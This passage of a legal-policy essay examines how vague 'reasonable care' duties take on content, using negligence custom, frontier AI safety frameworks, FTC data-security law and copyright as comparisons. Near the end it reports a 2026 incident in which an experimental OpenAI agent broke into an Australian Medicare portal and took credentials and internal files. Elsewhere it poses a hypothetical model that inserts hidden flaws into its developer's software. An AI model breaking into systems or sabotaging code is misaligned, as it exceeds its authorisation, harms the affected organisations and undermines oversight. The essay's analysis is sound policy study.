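Hurwitz and Lu surveyed only reported decisions, from many jurisdictions, and they acknowledge that the sample is neither comprehensive nor large enough for econometric analysis. They don't count how often compliance decided a case, so "almost never" is their reading of the sample, not a measured rate. The sample probably also omits some of the cases in which compliance mattered most, because no court writes an opinion when a company's record of compliance persuades an injured person to drop the claim.

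Hurwitz and Lu also disclose that they gave their outlines and case materials to ChatGPT, which looked for further patterns and drafted the survey and the discussion of AI liability, and that they then revised the draft. They once told ChatGPT that it had made at least one citation error and asked it to find an example. Some errors seem to have survived. One footnote cites a supposed Michigan case whose name combines those of a Pennsylvania decision and a New York one, and whose database number belongs to the New York decision. Individual citations therefore need checking before lawyers rely on them, but the main finding is fairly safe because it agrees with *The T.J. Hooper* and long-established negligence law.

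Hurwitz and Lu predict that AI standards will enter lawsuits mainly as evidence. An expert witness might use the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST, to explain to jurors how a competent company manages risk. But the guidance describes a process, so a company could follow it and still choose a poor test. Hurwitz and Lu give the example of a chatbot company whose governance process never addressed the foreseeable risk of self-harm among young users.

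Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic, and argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force through negligence law. The two views are partly compatible, since jurors may well hear about a standard that no statute requires. But the cases suggest that such a standard will have limited force. Its force could grow if jurors find "reasonable care" too open-ended and courts accept a well-known framework as good enough, a temptation Hurwitz and Lu recognise.

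### What frontier developers promise

Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

In a typical framework, the company lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It tests whether its models are approaching those thresholds. The company promises that if a model gets close, it will strengthen its safeguards against misuse and its protection of the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run it. If the safeguards aren't ready, it promises to hold back the model or stop developing it.

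| Element | Companies with it, out of 12 | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
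| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | None |
| Provision for updates | 12 | None |

*Published frameworks in December 2025, as compared by METR.*

Six companies had all nine elements: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A court could fairly treat weight security as something nearly every developer accepts in principle. It would have more trouble finding a custom on when to stop development, because a third of the companies had published no conditions for doing so.

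Companies with the same element can also define it differently. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risks if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta sets its thresholds by how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" an attack. Suppose a new model gives novices substantially more help than the tools of 2021 did, but only as much as a rival's model that is already on sale. If "uniquely" excludes help that people can already get elsewhere, the new model adds very little under Meta's test, and each company could excuse its own release by pointing to an earlier one.

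The companies also prepare for different dangers. Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Meta's covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Someone injured by a model that escaped its developer's control would therefore have less shared industry practice to cite than the victim of a cyberattack.

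Some of the companies' central promises are as open-ended as the law. Anthropic's safeguards were meant to reduce risk to "acceptable levels", and OpenAI promised safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" it. A judge who consulted these documents to learn what "reasonable" means would have to interpret those phrases too.

The frameworks are also only promises, and proving a custom requires evidence of what companies actually do. Statutes that require developers to follow their own frameworks should bring practice closer to those promises. But all twelve frameworks provide for updates, which can weaken or strengthen a promise, so a court would need to establish which version applied when the company made its decision.

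In 2026, Anthropic tightened its practice by starting to work with embedded evaluators (outsiders with access similar to an employee's) and by raising the security and alignment standard it requires before training its next generation of models.

### Anthropic's delay

The higher standard led to a visible delay. In September, Amodei had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic, which he runs, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

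Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. Amodei said the company needed the delay to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful.

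The six-week delay is decent evidence that such delays are feasible. By Amodei's account, US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a rival can no longer say that no serious competitor would give up six weeks. But a company with less money or a smaller lead could still say that a delay is not feasible for it.

Outsiders also need to know that the delay was real. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asks whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have anyway. Another replies that such a public false claim would probably provoke a whistleblower. A court could settle the question by ordering the company to produce its training schedules.

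Six weeks makes little sense as a benchmark for rivals. Anthropic's precaution was to reach a higher security standard before training, which it thought would take about six weeks. Another company might need no delay or six months, depending on how good its security already was. A court would have to know what standard Anthropic was trying to meet before it could hold other companies to that standard.

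The 14-day wait is easier to copy. Suppose a rival starts using a new model for research on the day it is ready, and the model inserts a hidden flaw into the company's software that later injures customers. If the model inserted the flaw on day 3, the injured customers could argue that a two-week wait for testing would have prevented it. If it did so on day 40, they would have to show that testing during the wait would have revealed the problem. In either case, they could cite *The T.J. Hooper* to argue that one careful company may be right and the others too lax. The rival would answer that a radio was cheap and proven, while the wait is costly and the company that devised it calls it an experiment.

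One company's voluntary decisions are also a weak basis for a custom. After an earlier temporary slowdown at Anthropic, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development. If several developers adopted the same waiting period and let outsiders check it, a court would have much better evidence of what is reasonable.

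### Whether liability discourages new precautions

Negligence law, like the framework statutes, can penalise a company for making a specific promise. If Anthropic once cut its 14-day wait to nine days and an accident followed, the injured people could cite its own policy as evidence of carelessness. They could cite no such policy against a rival that never promised to wait.

Hurwitz and Lu found that a company's departure from its own safety practice can be evidence of negligence if the departure increased the risk. But courts are reluctant to turn a voluntary policy into a legal duty unless someone relied on it or the company made the situation more dangerous. Other rules restrict using a company's later improvements to prove that it was careless before.

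*Torts and innovation* (Parchomovsky, 2008) argues that when courts measure care by custom, they in effect tax companies that try something new and subsidise those that copy conventional technology. For example, an AI developer might replace part of the usual testing with a better method that examines a model's internal workings. If that method still misses a danger, the developer has to explain why it departed from normal practice. A competitor that missed the same danger with the usual tests has an easier defence.

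This gives companies a reason to keep quiet about new precautions or describe them cautiously. Amodei calls Anthropic's measures "first steps" that the company hopes to formalise over time, which leaves it some room to change them.

Companies also have incentives in the other direction. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract talented staff and rivals adopt them to compete. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, so it deserves some caution, but the mechanism is plausible. A company that has already paid for a precaution also gains if the law makes its competitors pay for it.

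### Who writes the duty

If "reasonable" means whatever leading developers do, those developers set their own legal duty. Suppose they all test each model for four weeks. One company cuts this to three weeks to release a model sooner, and the others follow. After another round of cuts, they all test for two. After each round, a company can truthfully say that it meets the industry's standard of care.

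The copyright test has a similar problem, since a use can come to look like "normal exploitation" simply because people have started paying for it. Rothman (2007) points out that customs in intellectual property often develop to avoid litigation, and that unequal market power skews them. For example, a film-maker may buy a licence for a two-second clip that the law would have let her use for free, because a licence costs less than a lawsuit. If enough people do this, payment becomes customary and the owner's rights appear to grow. In AI safety, custom may well weaken obligations instead, because the companies that set it save money when it is lax.

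Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court can find that a whole industry is careless, so it need not accept industry custom as reasonable care. But the court then needs another measure of care, and Learned Hand's formula is little help with rare catastrophes. Courts may therefore rely on custom more for these risks than for others, even though they have less reason to trust it there.

*Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe*, a response to Rothman, accepts some of her doubts about copyright but defends custom in a wide range of negligence and contract cases. Custom is most trustworthy where the people at risk help to shape it. Barge owners who hire tugs every month can ask for radios or offer to pay more for a safer tow, yet Hand refused to defer to custom even there. The victims of a biological attack may never have dealt with the company whose model helped the attacker, and so may have had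 no influence on its testing.

The circularity is also weaker when some developers take more care than others, because a court can compare them, as Hand did with the tug owners. That comparison becomes harder as practices converge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported group, exists partly to identify best practices and support the development of standards. Sharing practices can spread good precautions quickly, but it can also leave a court without a more careful company to use as a comparison.

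The circularity matters less when someone uses custom to show that a company did too little. Eleven of twelve published frameworks promise security for model weights, so a developer that leaves its weights unprotected needs a strong justification. Following the common practice shows only that a developer is no worse than its peers.

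## How reasonable data security was filled in

Since the early 2000s, American law has increasingly required companies that hold personal data to protect it with "reasonable" security, and courts, regulators and industry groups have been working out in parallel what that means. As in frontier AI, the threats change quickly and companies know their own systems better than any official does. But data breaches are far more common than AI catastrophes, so regulators have had plenty of failures to learn from. Organisations reported 657 breaches to California's attorney general from 2012 to 2015, according to the California Department of Justice's *California Data Breach Report* (2016).

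### Settlements instead of rules

The main federal regulator of data security is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency. It had no data security statute that covered most companies, so it used section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Its earliest cases concerned deception. In 2002, for example, it alleged that Microsoft had overstated the security of its Passport login service (Milch and Bieler, *A New Decade and New Cybersecurity Orders at the FTC*, 2020). From 2005 the FTC also treated poor security as unfair, so a company could break the law even if it had promised nothing about its security. Nearly all of these cases ended in settlements, as the Third Circuit noted in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp* (2015).

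A practice is unfair under the Act if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. The FTC could have written a rule explaining what this means for passwords and firewalls. But Congress had made the agency's general rulemaking procedure burdensome by requiring industry-wide investigations and public hearings, and by 2010 the FTC had not used it for 32 years.

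In a typical settlement, the FTC published a complaint listing what the company had allegedly done wrong, along with a consent order the company had accepted, usually without admitting liability. The order required a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal data. The company had to put someone in charge, assess its risks, adopt safeguards against them, test those safeguards and hire an outside assessor every two years. These orders often lasted 20 years. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, but breaking an order could cost $16,000 per violation per day in the early 2010s.

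Milch and Bieler found that this wording changed little between the Microsoft order of 2002 and one against Uber in 2018, so little in the orders clarified what "reasonable" meant. Most of the detail was in the complaints.

### Whether settlements worked like common law

In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), Solove and Hartzog argued that the FTC's settlements had become the functional equivalent of common law, which judges develop case by case. The agency published its settlements and rarely contradicted earlier ones. Lawyers studied them closely and told clients to avoid practices that had got other companies into trouble. A former FTC attorney told Solove and Hartzog that internal memos typically cited earlier complaints and orders as precedent for bringing a new case.

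Solove and Hartzog compiled a detailed list of inadequate practices from the complaints, including storing data without encryption, leaving known flaws unfixed, keeping data longer than needed, failing to train employees and throwing records into unsecured dumpsters. They concluded that the standards had become specific enough to resemble rules. This fits Kaplow's point that a law can become more like a rule while its text stays the same.

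Unlike negligence cases, the settlements all came from a single agency, so they also avoided the kind of split between state courts that Niblett and colleagues found in construction law.

But a company that settles has not tested the FTC's view in court. It may settle a weak allegation to avoid bad publicity. Solove and Hartzog acknowledge that other interested parties have less chance to be heard in a settlement than in a lawsuit. Settlements do not formally bind the FTC in later cases. Much of the evidence that they worked as precedent comes from privacy lawyers and former FTC officials, who know the practice well but have some stake in its being seen as important.

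The complaints were also less informative than the list suggests, because the FTC usually alleged that several failings "taken together" were unreasonable. If a complaint lists weak passwords, unencrypted files, no staff training and slow repairs, a company with only the last two failings cannot tell whether it is breaking the law. Truth on the Market's *The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go* (2020) criticized even the FTC's newer, more specific orders for coming with no legal analysis.

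Joshua Wright, then an FTC commissioner, and Jan Rybnicek also criticised the case-by-case method. In a 2014 article, described in PogoWasRight's *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act*, they argued that the agency should issue formal guidelines instead. Their subject was unfair competition, which a century of cases had not clearly defined, so their argument applies only indirectly to data security.

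### *Wyndham* and fair notice

The hotel company Wyndham refused to settle. Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the data of hundreds of thousands of customers, which led to $10.6 million in fraudulent charges, according to Justia's *Fed. Trade Comm'n v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp* (2015). The FTC sued, and Wyndham (2014) argued on appeal that neither a command to "act reasonably" nor unlitigated consent orders gave companies fair notice of what the law required.

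In 2015 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the FTC. It held that a civil law regulating business fails to give fair notice only if it is "so vague as to be no rule or standard at all". The Act's definition of unfairness gave companies notice of a cost-benefit analysis, in which a court would compare the likely harm to consumers with the cost of stronger security. The court accepted that some cases would be borderline, but said a company had fair notice if it could foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful.

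The security failures the FTC alleged were clear-cut. It said Wyndham had no firewall at critical points in its network, did not encrypt certain customer files and let some users keep factory-set passwords. The court thought that after the second attack, at the latest, it should have been "painfully clear" to Wyndham that a court could find its security inadequate.

Wyndham's legal strategy also made the case easier for the FTC. Companies may be entitled to more precise notice when a court defers to an agency's interpretation. But Wyndham had insisted, seven times by the court's count, that the FTC had issued no interpretation that deserved deference. The court proceeded on that basis and applied the weaker notice requirement for ordinary statutes.

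The judges considered what a careful company could have learned from the FTC. In a 2007 guidebook, the agency had advised businesses to use firewalls and strong passwords and to "consider encrypting" sensitive data. A company could also have learned from earlier complaints. All five groups of allegations in a 2006 complaint against CardSystems, a payment processor, closely resembled allegations against Wyndham. But the court agreed with Wyndham that the consent orders were "of little use" for understanding the specific requirements of section 5, because the companies admitted no liability in them and the orders dealt mainly with what each company had to do in future.

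This supports Solove and Hartzog only in part. The complaints gave companies notice that particular practices could be unlawful, but did not establish that they were. The Third Circuit did not decide whether Wyndham's security had been unfair, and no court ever did, because Wyndham settled a few months later.

### *LabMD* and the vague order

LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, also fought the FTC. Around 2005 someone installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on its billing manager's computer, against company policy. The shared folder contained a 1,718-page file with the names, Social Security numbers and other details of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a security company, downloaded the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services. After LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

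An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's case against LabMD because the agency had not proved that consumers had suffered substantial injury or were likely to. The FTC's commissioners overruled the judge and ordered LabMD, which had by then stopped operating, to set up a programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal data. The agency had required much the same of other companies since 2002.

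In *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's order because it set only an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness". A company that disobeys an FTC order faces heavy penalties, so the order must specify what the company has to do. The court assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's negligence had been an unfair practice.

The court imagined what would happen if the FTC tried to enforce such an order. The FTC alleges that LabMD's programme lacks some measure, *x*. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need *x*, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC disagrees. Nothing in the order helps the judge choose between them. If the judge requires *x* anyway, the FTC can come back and ask for *y*, and then *z*, until the judge is effectively running the company's data security.

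Courts routinely decide between disagreeing experts in negligence trials, but an order is supposed to settle what the company must do before anyone punishes it for disobedience. The Eleventh Circuit suggested that a narrower order, such as one requiring LabMD to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs, might have been enforceable.

The ruling is compatible with *Wyndham*. The Solove blog TeachPrivacy observes that the court seemingly avoided a conflict by not deciding whether LabMD's conduct was unfair. Together, the two cases suggest that "reasonable" can be clear enough to hold a company liable for past conduct but too vague to serve as an order governing its future conduct.

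The FTC responded by making its orders more specific. Seven orders from 2019 still required a comprehensive security programme, but also named safeguards aimed at the problems in each complaint, such as yearly staff training, access controls, encryption and systems for installing software patches (FTC, 2020). The agency also gained the power to reject an outside assessor who did poor work, and senior officers had to certify each year that the company was complying.

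Milch and Bieler noticed that the word "reasonable" had almost disappeared from the security requirements in these orders. Companies instead had to adopt the listed safeguards "at a minimum", which left them wondering what else the FTC might want. Milch and Bieler doubted that the new orders would fare much better in the Eleventh Circuit. Their doubt seems justified for any unlisted measure, since the two experts would disagree about it as before. But the new orders are a real improvement for the measures they list, because a judge can decide fairly easily whether a company trained its staff last year.

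### One list as a minimum and as a defence

California and Ohio gave industry standards a larger role. California law requires businesses to use "reasonable security procedures and practices". In February 2016, Attorney General Kamala Harris published a data breach report that recommended a list of 20 security controls from the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit. Federal agencies had started the list in 2008, and experts from government and industry had developed it since. The controls include keeping an inventory of devices, fixing known flaws and limiting administrators' privileges.

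The report described the list as a minimum, stating that failure to implement all the controls that apply to an organisation's environment "constitutes a lack of reasonable security". The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Reasonable Security Becomes Reasonably Clear to the California Attorney General*, called this an attempt to "regulate-by-report". The criticism is fair, because the sentence reads like a rule even though the report also states that it is not state policy or legal advice. A company's lawyer would be unwise to ignore the report even though a court could.

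The controls are also less rigid than the sentence suggests. A small shop can count its computers by hand, while a large company may need software to find every device on its network. In 2021 the Center reorganised the list into 18 controls, so a company that follows the current version no longer has the 20 that the attorney general endorsed.

Ohio used the same list to protect companies. Under *Chapter 1354* of the Ohio Revised Code, which took effect in November 2018, a business has a defence against tort claims over a breach if its written security programme "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. The frameworks include the Center's controls and NIST's cybersecurity framework. When a framework is revised, the business must conform to the new version within a year.

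Suppose hackers steal customer records from two Ohio retailers. Retailer A defeats a negligence claim by showing that its security programme conforms to the NIST framework, even if one more precaution would have stopped the theft. Retailer B follows no framework, so it has to persuade a court that its security was reasonable. It is not automatically liable, because the legislature stated that it was not creating a minimum standard.

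Ohio's law does not remove the open-ended language, since someone must still decide whether a programme "reasonably" conforms. The right scale for a programme depends on five factors, which the law firm Locke Lord (2018) lists:

- the company's size and complexity
- the nature and scope of its activities
- the sensitivity of the information
- the cost and availability of security tools
- the company's resources

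The last factor is a significant choice. Unlike Britain's HSE, Ohio lets a poorer company do less and keep its defence.

### The turn to detailed rules

New York's Department of Financial Services, which also has rulemaking power under the RAISE Act, wrote a binding cybersecurity regulation for the banks, insurers and other financial companies it licenses. The regulation, which took effect in March 2017, required companies to report certain incidents within 72 hours and certify their compliance every year. It also required multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) for anyone reaching their internal networks from outside.

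The department amended the regulation in November 2023 and phased in the changes over two years. A company must now require multi-factor authentication for "any individual accessing any information systems," though some small businesses have narrower duties. An attacker who is already inside the network therefore has to pass another check. The company's security chief may approve an equally secure alternative in writing, but must review it at least once a year.

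The FTC moved the same way where Congress had made rulemaking easier for it. Its Safeguards Rule covers financial businesses other than banks, such as mortgage brokers, payday lenders and many car dealers. The original version took effect in 2003 and required much the same general programme as the consent orders. The FTC amended the rule in 2021, and most of the new requirements applied from June 2023. The amended rule requires companies to "protect by encryption all customer information" that they store or send over external networks, and to use multi-factor authentication. Companies that don't monitor their systems continuously must also have someone try to break into them every year and scan them for known weaknesses every six months.

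The history of encryption shows how gradual the change was.

| Year | Source | Treatment of encryption | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2003 | FTC complaints | One alleged failing among several | A warning to other companies |
| 2007 | FTC guidebook | Companies should "consider" it for sensitive data | Advice |
| 2016 | California report | Use it consistently on laptops and portable devices | Recommendation |
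| 2017 | New York regulation | Use controls "including encryption", based on a risk assessment | Binding on financial companies |
| 2019 | FTC orders | Required where it addresses an alleged problem | Binding on the company named |
| 2021 | FTC Safeguards Rule | Required for all customer information, stored or sent externally | Binding on non-bank financial companies |
| 2023 | New York amendment | A written policy must require encryption "that meets industry standards" | Binding on financial companies |

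Even the latest rules leave some room for judgment. Both regulators let companies protect stored data in another way if encrypting it is not feasible, and New York's reference to "industry standards" means technical practice still determines which encryption is good enough. The detailed rules mainly cover finance, so a clothing retailer outside them still has to work out what "reasonable" means from state law, old complaints and published frameworks.

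The European Union has kept a more open-ended duty. Article 32 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires "appropriate" technical and organisational measures, taking account of the state of the art, the cost and the risk. It mentions encryption only as an example. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled on the duty in case C-340/21, after hackers took data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency and published it. The court held that a breach does not by itself prove that the measures were inadequate. A national court must examine the measures themselves, and the organisation that controlled the data must prove that they were appropriate. The ruling does not list measures that organisations should adopt.

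### Whether the detail improved security

There is little evidence that more detailed rules reduce breaches. The FTC supported its 2019 changes with a study that linked having an IT executive in senior management to about a 35% lower probability of a reported breach. The study is somewhat relevant to the new duties of boards and senior officers, but it did not test whether specific orders work better than vague ones. Companies that promote their IT executives may also take security more seriously in other ways.

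California's breach report provides better evidence for individual precautions. Nearly all the software flaws that attackers exploited had been public, with a fix available, for more than a year. Encrypting portable devices could have protected the data of more than 2.7 million Californians. But the report examined organisations that had suffered breaches without comparing them with similar ones that had not. It shows that some basic measures would have helped, but does not show that a legal requirement would have led companies to carry them out properly.

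Federal security rules already applied to healthcare, but they let an organisation go without encryption if it documented why encryption was not reasonable and appropriate for it. In the California figures, a failure to encrypt data caused 55% of healthcare breaches, compared with 16% in other sectors. A stricter requirement might have prevented some of these breaches, although healthcare's many portable devices and old systems could also explain part of the gap.

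A company can also have a clear requirement and fail to follow it. In 2024 attackers used stolen login details to enter a server at Change Healthcare, a large American payment processor. The chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth, told Congress that the server lacked multi-factor authentication, although company policy required it for systems exposed to the internet.

The two FTC commissioners who voted against the 2021 Safeguards Rule warned that companies might spend limited money on box-ticking instead of their most serious risks. That danger is greatest for a company with unusual systems, while a small lender that has never considered encryption probably benefits from being told to use it.

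Breach statistics cannot easily settle the disagreement, because security rules often also require companies to report more incidents. Suppose a group of lenders suffers 100 breaches a year and reports 40 of them. A new rule cuts breaches to 70, but the lenders now report 63 of them. Breaches have fallen by 30%, yet reported breaches have risen by more than half. A fair test would compare similar companies that report in the same way but face different security requirements. Without such comparisons, it is much easier for regulators to show that companies have adopted the required measures than to show that customers' data is safer.

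## How far the copyright history applies to frontier AI

American regulators gave "reasonable" data security fairly detailed content within about 20 years. The copyright test has a much less encouraging record, and anyone who treats that record as a forecast for AI is relying on an analogy. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The three-step test was open-ended.
2. Its phrases gained content slowly and unevenly.
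3. This happened because there were few disputes, no court had the final word, and many of the people interpreting the test had a stake in the result.
4. Open-ended duties on frontier developers share these causes.
5. Those duties will therefore gain content slowly and unevenly too.

### Testing the premises

The copyright test was clearly open-ended, because delegates in Stockholm chose wording that governments with opposing views could all accept. AI laws mix open-ended standards with more specific requirements. A 72-hour reporting deadline, for example, is close to a rule, so the analogy can only apply to phrases such as "reasonable care", "appropriate safeguards" and "acceptable" risk.

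The test also developed unevenly. European judges made the position on illegal sources fairly clear but barely interpreted "legitimate interests". Calling its development slow needs some qualification, though, because governments had no practical way to get a ruling for most of the 33 years between the 1967 text and the first WTO rulings. They could in theory have taken a Berne Convention dispute to the International Court of Justice, but none did. The first rulings came within about six years of TRIPS giving governments access to WTO panels.

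The claim about causes is the weakest part of the argument. All three causes were present before 2000, so the copyright history alone cannot show which of them mattered. Later events suggest that more disputes and a final court are not enough to settle what a vague phrase means. After 2001, European courts heard a small but steady number of cases and the CJEU could rule definitively on EU law, yet most of the phrases stayed vague. American appeal courts decided hundreds of construction cases and still adopted exceptions that other states had rejected. Self-interest cannot be the whole explanation either, because WTO panellists and European judges had no obvious stake in the outcome and still avoided setting precise limits when they could decide a case without them.

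A better explanation may be that nobody had the job of writing down the details. Courts and panels only had to resolve the disputes in front of them. Japan's copyright agency and American financial regulators set out to write the details and produced some of the most specific content in either field. This is an inference from a few examples, though, and governments may ask officials for details mainly where they are easy to write.

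The suggested causes apply only partly to AI duties. No court cases have arisen from AI catastrophes, but smaller failures are common. By October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about cyber incidents involving its misaligned agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The EU and each American state have a final court, but none of them can settle what "reasonable" means for a developer that releases the same model worldwide. The worry about interpreters with a stake in the outcome applies fully, because developers write their own frameworks and, under the FRONTIER Act, would choose their own IVOs.

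### Four differences from copyright

The treaty test binds governments when they write copyright exceptions, whereas safety duties bind companies. A government that loses a WTO case can ignore the ruling by paying a modest sum, as the United States did when it paid $3.3 million and kept its exemption. A developer with $20 billion in annual turnover could face an EU fine of $600 million, so it has a much stronger reason to find out what the regulator wants. But European judges also applied the test to individual acts of copying, and the people doing the copying gained little certainty. The threat of a fine does not clarify a safety duty unless somebody specifies what the duty requires.

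Copyright losses are also easier to repair than the worst harms from AI. A court can award a songwriter ten years of lost royalties with interest, but no payment can restore the victims of an engineered pandemic. Payment also allowed the Swiss and German courts to compromise by permitting copying as long as right holders received a fee. Judges have no similar compromise for a release that might kill thousands of people. Slow clarification of the law is therefore far more harmful for AI, but this does not by itself make clarification any faster.

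People also use copyrighted works in fairly stable ways. Photocopying a journal article was much the same in 1997 as in 1967, so a precise ruling on it could have stayed useful for decades. A precise ruling on one AI model's safeguards would not stay useful nearly as long. But some duties depend much less on the technology. How soon a company should tell people that its agent broke into their server has little to do with how it trained the agent, so duties to notify may settle earlier than duties to contain agents.

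The most hopeful difference is that some AI regulators can demand information. The WTO panel had to rely on two governments' rival estimates of lost income, one at least 75 times the other. The European Commission can require documents from a developer, test the model itself, and learn from near misses that would never reach a court. These powers help only if officials know what to ask for. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet acknowledged in its review of a 2026 incident that developers have the best view of how their models behave (*Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*).

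The analogy therefore supports a narrower forecast than the original argument. An open-ended AI duty will probably stay vague for a long time if legislators leave it to courts and companies to specify. The copyright history is a poor guide to what will happen if they give that job to a well-informed regulator.

### Decades against months

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol in late June. Developers do not release models on a fixed schedule, but the table assumes that one company releases a major model every four months. It shows how many models the company would release before an open-ended phrase acquires a concrete meaning.

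| Wait | Length | Models released meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright test (1967) to first WTO rulings (2000) | 33 years | 99 |
| TRIPS (1994) to first WTO rulings (2000) | 6 years | 18 |
| Japan's exception (January 2019) to detailed guidance (March 2024) | About 5 years | 15 |
| EU AI Act in force (August 2024) to Code of Practice (July 2025) | 11 months | 2 |

*Assuming one major release every four months.*

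Even six years is too long for guidance on a particular model's safeguards. The EU Code came out much sooner because its drafters could write procedures without waiting for a dispute. Hurwitz and Lu consider it historically unusual to write standards for legal purposes so early in a technology's life. They say their intuition is that standards more often gain legal importance after a technology matures. One of their examples of a privately developed standard is PDF, which Adobe released in 1993 but became an international standard only in 2008.

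Early drafting saves years, but with few accidents to learn from, the drafters may make a duty more specific without making it more correct.

### The Medicare portal breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an experimental OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The agent lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal.

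The agent retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, according to the company statement reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the message about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. The email came 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI recorded it.

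The incident raises two questions about reasonable care. The first is how a developer should contain an agent so that it does not act where it has no permission. The second is whom the developer should notify, and how soon, when containment fails.

A court might never answer either question. No patient is known to have lost private data, and courts are often reluctant to compensate an organisation for purely financial losses, such as the cost of an investigation. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

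If Services Australia sued, a judge could decide whether OpenAI was careless to give this agent internet access without its usual safeguards, and might also ask whether the failed attempts at the other agency should have alerted OpenAI. The 29-day delay would be easier to judge, because an early phone call would have taken almost no effort. But a decision would probably take years, and a trial ruling would bind only OpenAI and Services Australia.

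Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that fail "to take reasonable steps" to stop their models causing harm. This would put the same vague word, "reasonable", into criminal law. When a reporter asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws, he did not answer directly. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are almost too rich to fine effectively. Tougher penalties would give executives more reason to be careful without clarifying which steps are reasonable.

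A regulator's guidance note could settle most of the notification question within months for every developer the regulator covers. It could name a contact point and a deadline, and explain when the notice period starts. If Australia had used a 72-hour deadline like New York's, and the period had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to give notice by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach.

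Guidance would be harder to write for containment, which includes faster detection. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, quotes the security researcher Ax Sharma, who thought the main lesson was how long detection had taken. A regulator could tell developers to monitor agents in real time and restrict their network access, but it would have more trouble specifying how good the monitoring must be, since agents' abilities keep changing.

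Australian officials have started this work but have not finished it. The PM&C review found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, and recommended that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November, less than five months after the breach. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date.

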